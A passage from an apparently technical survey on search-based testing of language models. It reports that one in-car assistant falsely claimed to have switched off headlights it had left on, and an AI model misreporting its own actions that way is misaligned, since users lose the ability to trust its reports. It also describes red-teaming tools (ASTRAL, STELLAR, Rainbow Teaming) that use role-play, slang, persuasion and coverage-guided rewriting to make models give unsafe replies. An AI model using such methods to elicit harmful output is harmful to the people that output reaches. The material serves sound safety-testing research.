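The second line has only a true or false value to test. The branch distance is 0 for true and 1 for false, so x = 10, x = 4,000 and even x = 4,199 all score 1, which gives the search no direction. Programmers call a yes/no variable a flag, so testers call this the flag problem. McMinn notes that an evolutionary search then performs no better than a random one.

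One remedy is to rewrite the program before testing so that the branch has a distance again. Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser (2021) did this for EvoSuite, the mature search-based tool for Java, in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance*. Their version replaces each true or false with a whole number, which is positive for true and zero or negative for false. The size of the number indicates how far the value is from switching. If reaching a branch requires an empty list, a list with two entries now scores better than a list with ten, whereas before both counted as "not empty". The program takes the smaller number for "a and b" and the larger for "a or b", which preserves every truth value.

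With this change, EvoSuite covered the affected branches more often. But these branches were much rarer than Vogl and colleagues had expected, even in the complex open-source classes they had picked, and EvoSuite's total coverage hardly rose.

In ordinary code, the flag problem affects a minority of branches, and a tool can often recover the comparison behind the flag. A yes/no verdict on a language model's reply is also a flag, and it is often the only feedback available. A tool cannot recover a comparison behind this flag, because no single line of code decides whether the model refuses.

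### A judge's grade as the fitness

The usual substitute is a judge's rating of each reply on a scale, for instance from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe. The search then looks for replies with lower ratings.

Suppose a genetic algorithm has a population of 20 prompts and the target refuses all of them. With yes/no verdicts, all 20 have the same score, so the algorithm chooses parents at random. A judge that gives grades might score a reply 0.7 if it began with a refusal but then described part of the method. The prompt that produced that reply is then more likely to become a parent.

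Grading only helps if the replies differ. If the model refuses all 20 prompts with the same sentence, the scores are equal again, and a finer scale doesn't solve this form of the flag problem. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) takes its feedback from inside the model instead, because verdicts on replies are too sparse when a model refuses most prompts.

A graded score may also lead the search away from the goal. McMinn gives the example of a program that sets r to 0 if d is 0, and to 1/d otherwise, where the target code runs only if `r == 0`. As d grows, r gets closer to 0, so the search moves further from d = 0, the input that reaches the target. Something similar could happen with a judge that grades a menacing speech by a fictional villain as unsafe. The search might then produce more and more menacing speeches without getting usable instructions for a crime.

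### A fixed grid of prompts

Before a search can start, the tester has to decide how to represent the inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *Search-Based Fuzzing* mentions single whole numbers, groups of values and XML documents. Sentences are harder to search because they have no natural order, so a search can't step from one to the next as it can from 10 to 11. Several tools therefore describe each prompt by a short list of features and have a language model write the text.

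Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, use three features:

- **Safety category**, with 14 values, such as animal abuse, financial crime, privacy violation and terrorism.
- **Writing style**, with six values: slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions.
- **Persuasion technique**, with five values: citing evidence, citing an expert, citing an authority, stating something false as fact, and appealing to logic.

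That makes 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells. One cell, for example, is for prompts about drugs or weapons that are written in slang and cite an expert. GPT-3.5 writes three prompts for each cell, 1,260 in total. A judge then classifies each reply as safe, unsafe or unknown.

Every added feature multiplies the number of cells, so ASTRAL also allows a smaller selection in which each pair of values from different features occurs together at least once. For these three features, 84 prompts can be enough. Each prompt covers one of the 14 × 6 = 84 pairs of category and style, and the tester can spread the five persuasion techniques over the prompts so that each technique also appears with every category and every style.

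Ugarte and colleagues compared ASTRAL's full set of 1,260 prompts with a random sample of the same size from BeaverTails, a published collection of harmful questions. ASTRAL's prompts drew nearly twice as many unsafe replies. The targets were models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the counts are out of date.

ASTRAL has no fitness function. It gives every cell the same number of prompts, whatever the results so far, although the failures in this experiment were very unevenly distributed. Each writing style had 14 × 5 × 3 = 210 prompts. With the version of ASTRAL that did not search the news, GPT-3.5 gave 271 unsafe replies, including 153 to role-play prompts (73% of the 210) and 10 to slang prompts (5%). Llama 2 gave 21 unsafe replies, nine of them to prompts in dialect and none to role-play. Using far more role-play would therefore have helped a tester with GPT-3.5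 but been a mistake with Llama 2. Since the weak spot differs between models, it makes sense to look for it during the run and shift the effort there.

### STELLAR

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich did this in *STELLAR* (January 2026) by adding an evolutionary search to the features. They tested the safety of general models and the quality of in-car assistants. STELLAR divides the features into three groups. Style features include politeness, slang and persuasion. Content features set the subject, such as a safety category or, for a car's navigation system, a restaurant's cuisine and price. Perturbation features damage the text in ways that real users might, with missing words, typing errors, fillers such as "hm", or words that sound like the intended ones.

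STELLAR starts with 20 random combinations of features. For each combination, a generator model writes a prompt, the target replies, and GPT-4o-mini grades the reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The better combinations become parents. If the parents are (restaurant, Italian, rating 4) and (bar, German, rating 5), crossover might swap the cuisines to give (restaurant, German, rating 4) and (bar, Italian, rating 5). Mutation might then change the restaurant to a bakery.

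STELLAR can mutate ratings by small amounts, as hill climbing does with numbers, because ratings have an order. Venue types have no order, so STELLAR replaces them with a random other value. It also deletes prompts too similar to earlier ones.

After the search, the judge model gives every reply a yes/no verdict, and those judged unsafe count as failures. Sorokin and colleagues use these verdicts to allow a fair comparison with ASTRAL. During the search they use grades instead, because a yes/no answer gives the search too little direction. They did not run the search with yes/no verdicts, so their results don't show how much the grades help. The same model gives both the grades and the verdicts, so the search may favour replies that the judge wrongly considers unsafe, and these may then be counted as failures.

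The safety study compared STELLAR with three methods that ignore earlier results: ASTRAL, random choice of features, and 4-wise testing, which aims to cover every combination of values for any four features. Each method had two hours per model, or roughly 1,000 prompts, and the team repeated each run six times. STELLAR found the most failures on all six models. The share of its prompts that caused a failure ranged from 27% on GPT-5-Chat to 80% on Mistral 7B, a small open model. On average, this share was 2.2 times that of the best other method. ASTRAL did better than both random choice and 4-wise testing on only two of the six models, so covering the grid evenly apparently improved little on choosing cells at random.

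Sorokin and colleagues justify the search by the size of the space. Eight features with five values each have 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and testing them all at five seconds each would take more than 22 days. For the safety study, however, they report only 5,600 combinations, which would take less than eight hours. (This count must be wrong if it includes the slang feature, which has three values, because 5,600 is not divisible by three.) If the count is roughly right, a tester could try one prompt for every combination overnight and would not need a search. The argument is much stronger for the navigation study, whose 11,664,000 combinations would take about 675 days at the same speed.

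Navigation also allows a better fitness function, because the assistant returns its suggestion as structured data. If a driver asks for an Italian restaurant with a rating of at least 4 and the assistant suggests a Chinese one with a rating of 3.5, STELLAR can compare the request and the result field by field and add up the differences, much as it would add branch distances. A judge grades only the wording of the reply, including whether it is relevant and reasonably brief. STELLAR again found more failures than random and 4-wise testing, with 24% to 39% of its prompts leading to failures, depending on the model behind the assistant. Over both studies, it found 2.5 times as many failures as the other methods on average, and up to 4.3 times as many.

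A BMW expert with seven years' experience of testing navigation systems reviewed nine types of failure that the team had found in the company's own system, and considered all nine realistic. BMW's earlier testing had missed two of them. In one, a slightly altered request caused the assistant to misunderstand a name. In the other, the assistant told the driver to apply a database filter. The perturbation features were useful, since a request beginning "Schau me please a bar" was enough to make the assistant answer in German.

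*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the safety comparison in September with a partly newer set of models. The results bear on the flag problem because two of these models seldom failed. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B, random choice found about 21 failures per run, or roughly 2% of the prompts, while STELLAR found 91 and 155. STELLAR's advantage was proportionally smaller on the much weaker DeepSeek-V2-16B, where it found 412 failures and random choice found 198. So even at a failure rate of 2%, the replies varied enough to direct the search. This might not be true for a model that fails on one prompt in a million, since the first 20 prompts would almost certainly contain no failure and might not contain a near miss either.

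### Keeping the best input in every cell

Like other tools that build on earlier successes, STELLAR tends to keep finding similar failures. In the first STELLAR study, the team grouped similar failures into clusters and counted how many each method reached. On Mistral 7B, random choice reached 92% of the clusters and STELLAR 82%, although STELLAR found far more failures. Random choice also reached more clusters on three of the other five models.

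Quality-diversity search avoids this by dividing the input space into a grid and keeping the best input found so far for each cell. The program compares each new input only with the one already in its cell, so a strong input can't displace a weaker one in another cell.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues applied this to red-teaming in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), which influenced many later tools. Their grid had the type of harm along one side and the style of attack along the other. The program took a prompt from the grid, picked a cell, and had a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell. It then sent the new prompt to the target. If the cell already had a prompt, a judge compared the target's replies to both prompts and kept the prompt that drew the more harmful reply. The targets were models of the Llama 2 generation, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about current models,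 but the method is still in use. RoleFUZZER likewise keeps the scenario that led to the worst breach in each of its 64 cells.

The grid also preserves near misses. In a version with grades, where lower is better, the cell for fraud and role-play might contain a prompt graded 0.3. The program would then drop a new prompt for that cell graded 0.4. But if the cell for fraud and slang were empty, the program would keep even a prompt graded 0.9 there. A later rewrite of that prompt may do better, or may work in a different cell. An ordinary genetic algorithm with a population of 20 would probably lose the prompt within a generation or two. In this respect, quality-diversity search is closer to AFL, which kept `bxxx` although it crashed nothing, than to LLM-Fuzzer.

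Testers of neural networks had used such grids before. DeepHyperion, which Sorokin and colleagues discuss in their second paper, places test inputs on a map of interpretable characteristics. It chooses new inputs based on where they fall on the map and how full that region is.

When a cell contains more than one weakness, the approach records only one of them. For example, if a model has two unrelated weaknesses to role-play about fraud, the program keeps the prompt for one and discards the prompt for the other. A finer grid would separate the two, but only if the tester knew which feature to add.

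### Rewarding distance from earlier failures

STELLAR-D, the main subject of the second paper, looks for varied failures without keeping a grid of winners. It gives every prompt a second score for its distance from an archive of earlier failures. To measure this distance, a small model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A failing prompt joins the archive only if it is far enough from everything already there.

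The algorithm doesn't add the two scores together. It ranks one prompt above another if it is better on both, or better on one and equal on the other. Take three prompts, for which a low grade and a large distance are good:

| Prompt | Judge's grade | Distance from the archive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 |

B is better than C on both scores, so the search discards C first. A came closer to a failure than B, but B is less like earlier candidates, so both can stay in the population.

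STELLAR-D also regularly replaces some of the worst-scoring prompts that did not cause a failure with new random ones. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several candidates for each replacement and picks the one furthest from the archive.

Sorokin and colleagues tested both on the safety task, on two navigation assistants and on two assistants that control car functions such as windows and heating. They ran more than a million tests in all. They again grouped similar failures into clusters. A method that found more failures would reach more clusters for that reason alone, so this time they drew equal-sized samples from each method's failures. The table shows the safety results, averaged over six models.

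| Method | Failures per run | Clusters reached by equal samples |
|---|---|---|
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| 4-wise | 83 | 61% |
| Random | 77 | 65% |

The second score made the failures more varied but reduced their number by over 40%. The paper describes the difference in failures between STELLAR and the two new versions as statistically insignificant on this task, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. On GPT-4o, for instance, STELLAR averaged 216 failures with a standard deviation of 17, and STELLAR-D averaged 96 with a standard deviation of 9.

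Random choice had the most varied failures. It spreads its prompts over the features from the start and has no feedback to draw them together. Comparing samples of equal size also favours it. On GPT-OSS-120B, a sample of STELLAR's failures reached 25% of the clusters and a sample of the random ones 54%, but the samples left out most of STELLAR's 155 failures and hardly any of the 21 random ones. A developer who looked at everything STELLAR found might see failures from more than 25% of the clusters. However, random choice also usually reached more clusters in the first study, which compared complete sets.

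STELLAR-DS compared better on the other systems. For BMW's navigation assistant, its samples reached 99% of the clusters, while STELLAR and random choice each reached 94%, and it also found more failures than random choice. Over all five systems, STELLAR-DS and random choice both reached 78%, and STELLAR reached 72%. For BMW's car-control prototype, the guided searches found significantly more failures than the other methods on only one of three models. Plain STELLAR is therefore usually the better choice for a tester who wants as many failures as possible. A tester who wants many different failures could start with random prompts and add STELLAR-DS if those find too little.

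One weakness of the distance score is that it compares only the prompts. Two prompts on different subjects can be far apart and still succeed for the same reason, for example because the model's safeguards weaken whenever it plays a character. STELLAR-D would reward the second prompt as a new discovery. It also builds every prompt from the tester's list of features, so even the prompt furthest from the archive combines values from that list.

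### A failure that fits no cell

A compiler can automatically list a program's branches, including those the programmer has forgotten. For ASTRAL and STELLAR, by contrast, people chose the features by thinking about what might go wrong. A full grid therefore shows only that the tester has tried everything on their list, which may be incomplete.

Ugarte and colleagues point out that a model may be safe in one language and unsafe in another, but none of ASTRAL's three features covers language. If a model refused all 1,260 prompts in English but answered the same prompts in Zulu, ASTRAL would report 420 cells covered and no failures. The tester could add language as a fourth feature. With ten languages, the grid would grow to 4,200 cells and 12,600 prompts, and the tests would find the problem if Zulu were among the ten. The larger grid would still miss a failure that appears only after several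 turns of conversation, because each test is a single prompt.

Other failures don't belong to any of the categories. In the car-control study, a user complained that the headlights were on and told the assistant to get everything done. The assistant replied that they were off, but it hadn't switched them off. None of ASTRAL's 14 categories, which include animal abuse, fraud and hate speech, covers this failure. STELLAR's car-control features include the headlights and the style of the request, but none represents falsely claiming to have completed an action.

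The team's tests still caught the failure, because the fitness function compared the state of the car after the request with the state the user had asked for. This comparison doesn't require anyone to predict how the assistant will fail. It also revealed cases in which the assistant changed something the user hadn't mentioned. ASTRAL's judge would have been less likely to catch the failure, because it evaluates only the reply, and "headlights off" contains nothing unsafe.

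A prompt can fill a cell without testing the failure that the cell represents. One example prompt from Ugarte and colleagues cites child psychologists and asks how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse. It fits its cell because it mentions child abuse and appeals to authority. But a helpful answer would be harmless, and a model that gives one might still help an abuser. The tool counts the cell as covered anyway, and a tester would have to read the prompts to notice the problem.

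Reading the tests also showed that false confirmations were a separate category. The fitness function scored a headlight left on as a mismatch, whether the assistant had claimed to turn it off or had ignored the request. A BMW expert told the two apart by reading 20 tests from each cluster, comparing the replies with what the car had done, and working out the types of failure from them.

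## Measuring how much of a system has been tested

Code coverage guides the search in a fuzzer such as AFL, which keeps a mutated file if it caused a new jump between blocks of code. Testers also use coverage to judge how thorough a finished set of tests was. They usually report it as a percentage, such as the share of a program's lines that at least one test ran (statement coverage) or the share of possible branch outcomes that occurred (branch coverage).

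Coverage can be rough when it only guides a fuzzer's search. AFL's table records some different jumps as the same one, and it counts a loop that ran four times instead of three as new behaviour, a distinction that would make little sense in a coverage percentage. This hardly matters as long as the fuzzer keeps enough useful inputs. Coverage used to measure thoroughness has to be more exact, because somebody may rely on a figure like 80% to decide whether to write more tests. A red-teamer needs a substitute for code coverage in both roles, and one that guides the search well may still be a poor measure of how much has been tested.

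### What a coverage criterion needs

A coverage criterion is a rule that lists what a set of tests must exercise. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that under any such rule, adding a test should never lower the coverage, the order of the tests should not affect it, and it should have a known maximum.

Statement coverage has all three. Suppose a program has ten lines, test A runs lines 1 to 6, and test B runs lines 1 to 3, 7 and 8. A covers 60% of the lines and B covers 50%. Together they cover 80%, whichever runs first, and running A again changes nothing. The maximum is 100%, which gives developers a possible place to stop, but real programs often contain code that no input can reach, so developers aim for a reasonable level instead.

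These properties come from counting items on a fixed list, where an item stays covered once a test has covered it. A grid of input categories, such as ASTRAL's 420 cells, has the same properties for the same reason, although people write that list by hand. It is much less obvious which items to count inside a neural network.

Full coverage does not mean that the program is correct. Consider two lines from a shop's software:

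`if discount > 0:`

`    price = price - discount`

A test with a price of 20 and a discount of 5 runs both lines, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50% because the condition was never false. Adding a second test with no discount raises branch coverage to 100%. Neither test reveals that a discount of 30 would reduce the price to −10.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. A network runs as a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. The code has branches, but *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that many of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which are the same for every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware, and found that ten randomly chosen inputs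 ran every line of code in each network.

They proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from earlier units and outputs a single number, its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation, in at least one test, exceeds a threshold the tester chooses.

(The formula in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the accompanying experiments use "at least one". Under the printed version, adding tests could lower the coverage.)

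With a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most 33% of the neurons in any network, and no more than 1.5% in the three large image classifiers. Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage was a much better measure than code coverage. It is harder to satisfy, but a low figure doesn't show that the missing neurons matter. Their better evidence comes from a network of 268 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, in which an image activated about 84 neurons on average. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common, compared with 46 for two images of different digits, so the set of active neurons does reflect the content of the image.

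Pei and colleagues justify the idea by analogy with a program that malfunctions only on the input `0xdeadbeef`, a four-byte value that random tests are as unlikely to produce as `bad!`. They argue that ordinary test images may similarly never activate an unusual combination of neurons. Their example is a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one neuron for redness and another for noses. The network might mistake a clown with a red nose for a car, and most test sets would miss this error because they contain no clowns.

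Neuron coverage would not reveal that a combination of features is untested. A picture of a red car covers the neuron for redness, and an ordinary face covers the neuron for noses, so both count as covered even though no test has activated them together. Some later criteria do count combinations, but there are many to cover. A layer of 4,096 neurons has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 = 8,386,560 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of active and inactive, so a single layer adds more than 33 million items.

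The DeepXplore tool uses neuron coverage to guide its search. It alters an image until networks trained for the same task disagree about it, while also trying to activate a neuron that no earlier image has activated. It found thousands of disagreements, including one in which a driving network steered into a guard rail after the image was made slightly darker. To measure what coverage contributed, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on handwritten digits three times with the coverage goal and three times without it. With the goal, coverage was little more than one percentage point higher, and the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements.

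They still counted this as a success because their measure of diversity rose by 7% to 30%. But that measure is the average distance between each altered image and its original, so it would also rise if the tool simply made larger changes of the same kind.

### The choice of threshold

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) illustrate how the threshold affects coverage with a network of six neurons, five in a hidden layer and one at the output. They scale the activations between 0 and 1. For one input, four of the six neurons are above 0, so coverage at a threshold of 0 is 4/6, or 67%. Only one is above 0.75, so coverage at that threshold is 1/6, or 17%.

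Large networks are even more sensitive to the threshold. For a 56-layer image classifier, the original test images covered 95% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 27% at 0.2, 5% at 0.5 and 1% at 0.75. A low threshold leaves almost nothing for new tests to cover. Odena and Goodfellow cite an experiment in which 25 random images were enough for nearly 100% coverage of a digit classifier. A high threshold leaves more neurons to cover, but no theory establishes which value is right. Statement coverage needs no threshold, because a line of code either ran or did not.

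For any fixed threshold, neuron coverage has the three properties that Kim and colleagues ask for. It remains to be seen whether test sets that cover more neurons also find more failures.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on eight networks that recognised digits or objects or steered a car. They modified two standard adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to cause an error, by adding a term that rewards even activation across a layer and so raises neuron coverage. They varied the weight of this term and other settings to produce 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each of the 64 combinations of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, they then calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of its images that caused errors.

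Coverage had a strong positive correlation with failures (0.7 or more) in only two of the 64. In 33 the correlation was negative, though often weak. The sign of the correlation could also change with the threshold the tester chose. For one digit network under one of the attacks, the correlation on the same images was −0.67 at a threshold of 0, 0.76 at 0.2 and 0.04 at 0.75.

Higher coverage also tended to come with less natural images. The correlation between coverage and naturalness was negative in 44 of 64 results and strongly positive in one.

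The experiment is somewhat unfair to neuron coverage, because the added term and the attack compete for the same small change to the image. The average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight, so some of the negative correlations probably reflect this competition. The study is therefore good evidence against raising neuron coverage for its own sake, which Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against, but weaker evidence about the coverage of test suites built in other ways.

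### Distance and spread instead of a threshold

Odena and Goodfellow's tool, TensorFuzz, uses coverage to guide fuzzing rather than to report a percentage. It reads the activations of a chosen layer as a list of numbers and finds the most similar list from earlier inputs. If the distance between the two lists exceeds a set limit, the input counts as new and joins the corpus. Suppose the layer has two neurons, the limit is 1 and the corpus holds one input, with activations (1, 2). An input with activations (1.2, 2) is 0.2 away, so the tool discards it. An input with activations (4, 6) is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away, so the tool keeps it. Without the limit, almost every input would count as new and the fuzzer would have no guidance.

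In one test, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately trained a digit classifier with a formula that could cause numerical errors. No image in the standard dataset triggered an error, but TensorFuzz quickly found images that did.

The same rule would fail as a measure of thoroughness because it has no maximum and the number of inputs it keeps can depend on their order. Suppose there is a single neuron, a distance limit of 1, and three inputs with activations 0, 0.8 and 1.6. In that order, the tool keeps two inputs, 0 and 1.6, and discards 0.8 as too close to 0. If 0.8 comes first, the tool keeps only that input because both of the others are within 0.8 of it. This matters little in fuzzing, since the fuzzer will soon try other inputs.

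Yuan, Pang and Wang intended Neural Coverage (NLC), which they introduced in 2023, to measure testing as well as guide it. NLC has no threshold. For a single neuron, it is the variance of the activations, or their average squared distance from the mean. For a layer, it is the average absolute value of all the variances and covariances (a covariance measures how far two neurons vary together). The network's total is the sum over its layers.

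Kim and colleagues show that the variance of a neuron's activations cannot be a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, even though the larger set contains every test in the smaller one and the added tests might be the ones that reveal a fault.

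Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any tests that would lower the value. The result then depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the variance goes from 0 to 25, and then to 62.5 when +10 and −10 are added. If +10 and −10 come first, it goes to 100 and stays there. To measure this effect, Kim and colleagues shuffled two standard sets of test images 20 times each. Depending on the network, the lowest value was 0.8% to 4.2% below the highest for the simpler images and 7.5% to 10.4% below for the more complex ones.

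NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot read it as the fraction of a system that has been tested. In these experiments, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, although NLC is meant to describe every layer.

Thresholds are arbitrary, but by dividing a continuous quantity into separate items they provide the properties that NLC lacks. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure, perhaps one based on volume, could have them too. A simple example is the range of a neuron's activations. Activations of +10 and −10 give a range of 20, adding +5 and −5 leaves it at 20, and the order makes no difference. But the range has no maximum unless someone sets limits on the activations.

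### Coverage in language models

Most of this work concerned image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven criteria to language models from 2018 to 2023 with at most 7 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards, but they share the basic transformer design of later ones.

A tester must first decide what counts as a neuron's activation. A transformer processes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron produces a separate number for each token. Ren and colleagues average these numbers over the whole text, so a neuron with an activation of 0.9 on one token and 0 on nine others has an average of 0.09 and remains uncovered even at their lowest threshold, 0.25. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses only the last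 token of the prompt and sets the threshold separately for each model, from 0.1 for the smallest to 50 for the largest. The "neuron coverage" figures in the two studies therefore measure different things, and those of Zhou and colleagues are not comparable between models.

In their main experiment, Ren and colleagues took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and measured the coverage. They then added 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model got wrong. In one task, which was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the model's answer.

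The first results look promising. One criterion measures the share of neurons whose activation exceeds the highest value seen in training. For Llama-2, adding the erroneous texts raised this share from 45% to between 62% and 68%, depending on how the team had altered the texts.

But the altered texts are new and contain odd spellings, which alone might raise coverage. As a control, the team added altered copies that the model still got right, for example with "Htow" for "How". For models of Llama's type, these harmless copies raised the same criterion by 21.8 percentage points on average, and the copies that caused errors raised it by 22.6. Across all criteria and model types, the copies that caused errors added only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones (the paper gives 0.32% in its findings and 0.28% beside the table).

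Ren and colleagues found that many of these small differences were statistically significant, so the activations probably do contain a trace of the error, but it is too small to help a tester. Almost all of the increase came from the strangeness of the texts.

The same experiment confirms the objection to NLC. The original form of NLC fell in all 13 combinations of model, task type and attack when the team added erroneous texts. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that 5,000 failing tests had made the test suite worse.

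Ren and colleagues also tried using coverage to guide test generation. Starting from 1,000 texts, they made 10,000 mutants by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided versions added a mutant to the queue if it raised coverage, much as AFL does. The table gives the number of mutants that changed a model's answer.

| Guidance | Failures among 10,000 mutants |
|---|---|
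| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Activations above or below the range seen in training | 1,815 |
| Activations above that range only | 1,801 |
| All three together | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage by itself made no real difference. The gain was 15 failures, and chance alone would typically shift the count by about 50 if the mutants were independent. The three criteria together found 456 more failures than random mutation, a useful improvement of 29%. However, they took about 265 seconds, and Ren and colleagues give no time for random mutation, so it is unclear whether random mutation would have caught up given the same time.

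Coverage was better for detecting repetitive tests. In 26 of 33 cases, the criteria ranked the sets in the expected order, with a varied set of texts above sets made of slightly altered copies of a few texts. In 30 of 33 cases, they ranked a set with two categories of text above sets with only one.

Kim and colleagues had criticised this kind of test when Yuan and colleagues used it for images, because copies that look alike to a person may still produce varied activations in the network. They found that noisy copies of 100 well-spread images matched the activations of the full test set over 100 times more closely than noisy copies of 100 similar images did, so a set made of copies is not always a poor one. Still, a tester whose fuzzer has produced thousands of prompts could use coverage to check whether most are near-duplicates.

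### Recognising a jailbreak

Zhou and colleagues used actual jailbreaks and came to a much more favourable conclusion. They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and measured neuron coverage in the models' attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another. Adding 500 paraphrases of these queries raised coverage by an average of 3% of its original value, while adding 500 jailbreaks raised it by 15%. In Llama-2, coverage rose from 51% to about 53% with the paraphrases and to about 61% with the jailbreaks.

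They then built a detector that counts the active neurons in every block of the model for each query. A small network uses these counts to classify the query as ordinary or as a jailbreak. After training on 2,500 queries of each kind, the detector was right 93.61% of the time on average over three models. It also recognised most jailbreaks made by methods not seen in training. It did worst on attacks that add a machine-generated string of characters to a harmful question, missing 11.5% to 23% of them, depending on the model. It also raised false alarms, and for one model it flagged 18% of the ordinary questions in a separate collection.

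Detecting attacks is a different task from measuring how thorough a set of tests is. A detector compares one query with labelled examples of attacks, whereas measuring thoroughness requires knowing something about the attacks that nobody has tried. If a tester writes 500 jailbreaks that all use the same role-play template, the detector may recognise all 500, but the tester still won't know which other kinds of jailbreak are missing.

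Coverage doesn't resolve this either. The 500 jailbreaks raised Llama-2's coverage to 61%, but the remaining 39% of neurons might respond to untried attacks, to questions about chemistry or cooking, or to almost nothing. Since nobody knows which, a tester can't tell whether 61% is a good result.

It is also unclear why the jailbreaks raised coverage so much. Two of the four models had no safety training, so a jailbreak had no refusals to get around, yet coverage still rose by 8% and 24%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unusual templates and instructions in jailbreaks could be part of the reason. Their test suites include harmful questions without a jailbreak, but they lack a good control for this, such as elaborate role-plays that end in a request for a cake recipe. When Ren and colleagues used harmless alterations as a control, most of the apparent effect disappeared, although the failures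 they studied were wrong classifications, not harmful replies.

Coverage worked well as a guide for finding jailbreaks in a small trial by Zhou and colleagues. They started with five jailbreaks for Llama-2 and had GPT-4 rewrite them over five rounds. One version of the search continued from the rewrite that raised coverage most, and the other from a random one. Each version produced 250 prompts. In the fifth round, there were 32 successful jailbreaks with coverage and 12 with random choice.

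This is a far larger advantage than Ren and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues call the trial preliminary, and it covers one model from 2023, but coverage plays the same role in it as in AFL. A prompt can be worth keeping because it caused something new inside the model, even if the model refused it, so guidance by coverage might ease the flag problem. The method requires access to the model's activations. Developers have that access for their own models, and anyone has it for models with published weights, but outside testers who can only send prompts and read replies do not.

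### Code coverage has critics too

A defender of neuron coverage could answer that its critics expect too much, because code coverage is also a weak predictor of whether tests find bugs. For example, the test suite for the discount program covered every branch but missed an obvious fault.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) made the best-known case for this view in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each suite caught. Larger suites usually cover more code and catch more faults, so size alone could make coverage and faults caught rise together. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between the two was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than simple ones at indicating how many faults a suite would catch. They advised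 developers to use coverage to find neglected parts of a program, not as a target for test quality.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce replied in the same year with *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They pointed out that a developer seldom has thousands of test suites to choose between for one program, and usually wants to know whether a single suite is any good. So they compared suites across many open-source projects, and found that statement coverage was the best predictor of the share of planted faults a suite caught, ahead of branch coverage and other more demanding criteria.

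In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) objected to holding suite size fixed. On their view, size is largely a result of pursuing coverage, since a developer who wants to raise coverage from 60% to 80% adds as many tests as that requires. Comparing only suites of equal size therefore removes part of the benefit that the comparison is supposed to measure. This seems right for a developer who uses coverage to decide what to test next. But the weaker correlation that Inozemtseva and Holmes found still matters to someone who must choose between two suites of 100 tests.

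In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours each. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found. However, the ranking of the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with their ranking by bugs, and the fuzzer with the most coverage did not necessarily find the most bugs. Even when the overall correlation is strong, fuzzers with similar results can rank differently on the two measures. Coverage can therefore show that a fuzzer is making progress, but it is not enough to determine which of two good fuzzers is better.

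A weak correlation with failures is therefore not enough reason to dismiss neuron coverage, since by that standard the results of some studies would also be reason to dismiss code coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues make the same comparison and do not call neuron coverage useless.

### An unexecuted line and an inactive neuron

Low code coverage is informative even if high coverage is not, and this doesn't depend on any correlation. If no test runs a line, no test can have revealed a bug in it. Suppose the shop's programmer had typed `price + discount` by mistake. Any number of tests without a discount would pass, because none of them would run that line. The coverage report would list the line as unexecuted, and the programmer would know what kind of test was missing.

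Nobody has established a similar statement for neurons. With a threshold of 0.75, a neuron that reaches only 0.74 in a test counts as uncovered, but it passes on almost the same value as a neuron at 0.76. The test has still used the neuron's connections to later neurons, so an error in those connections could have shown up in the result.

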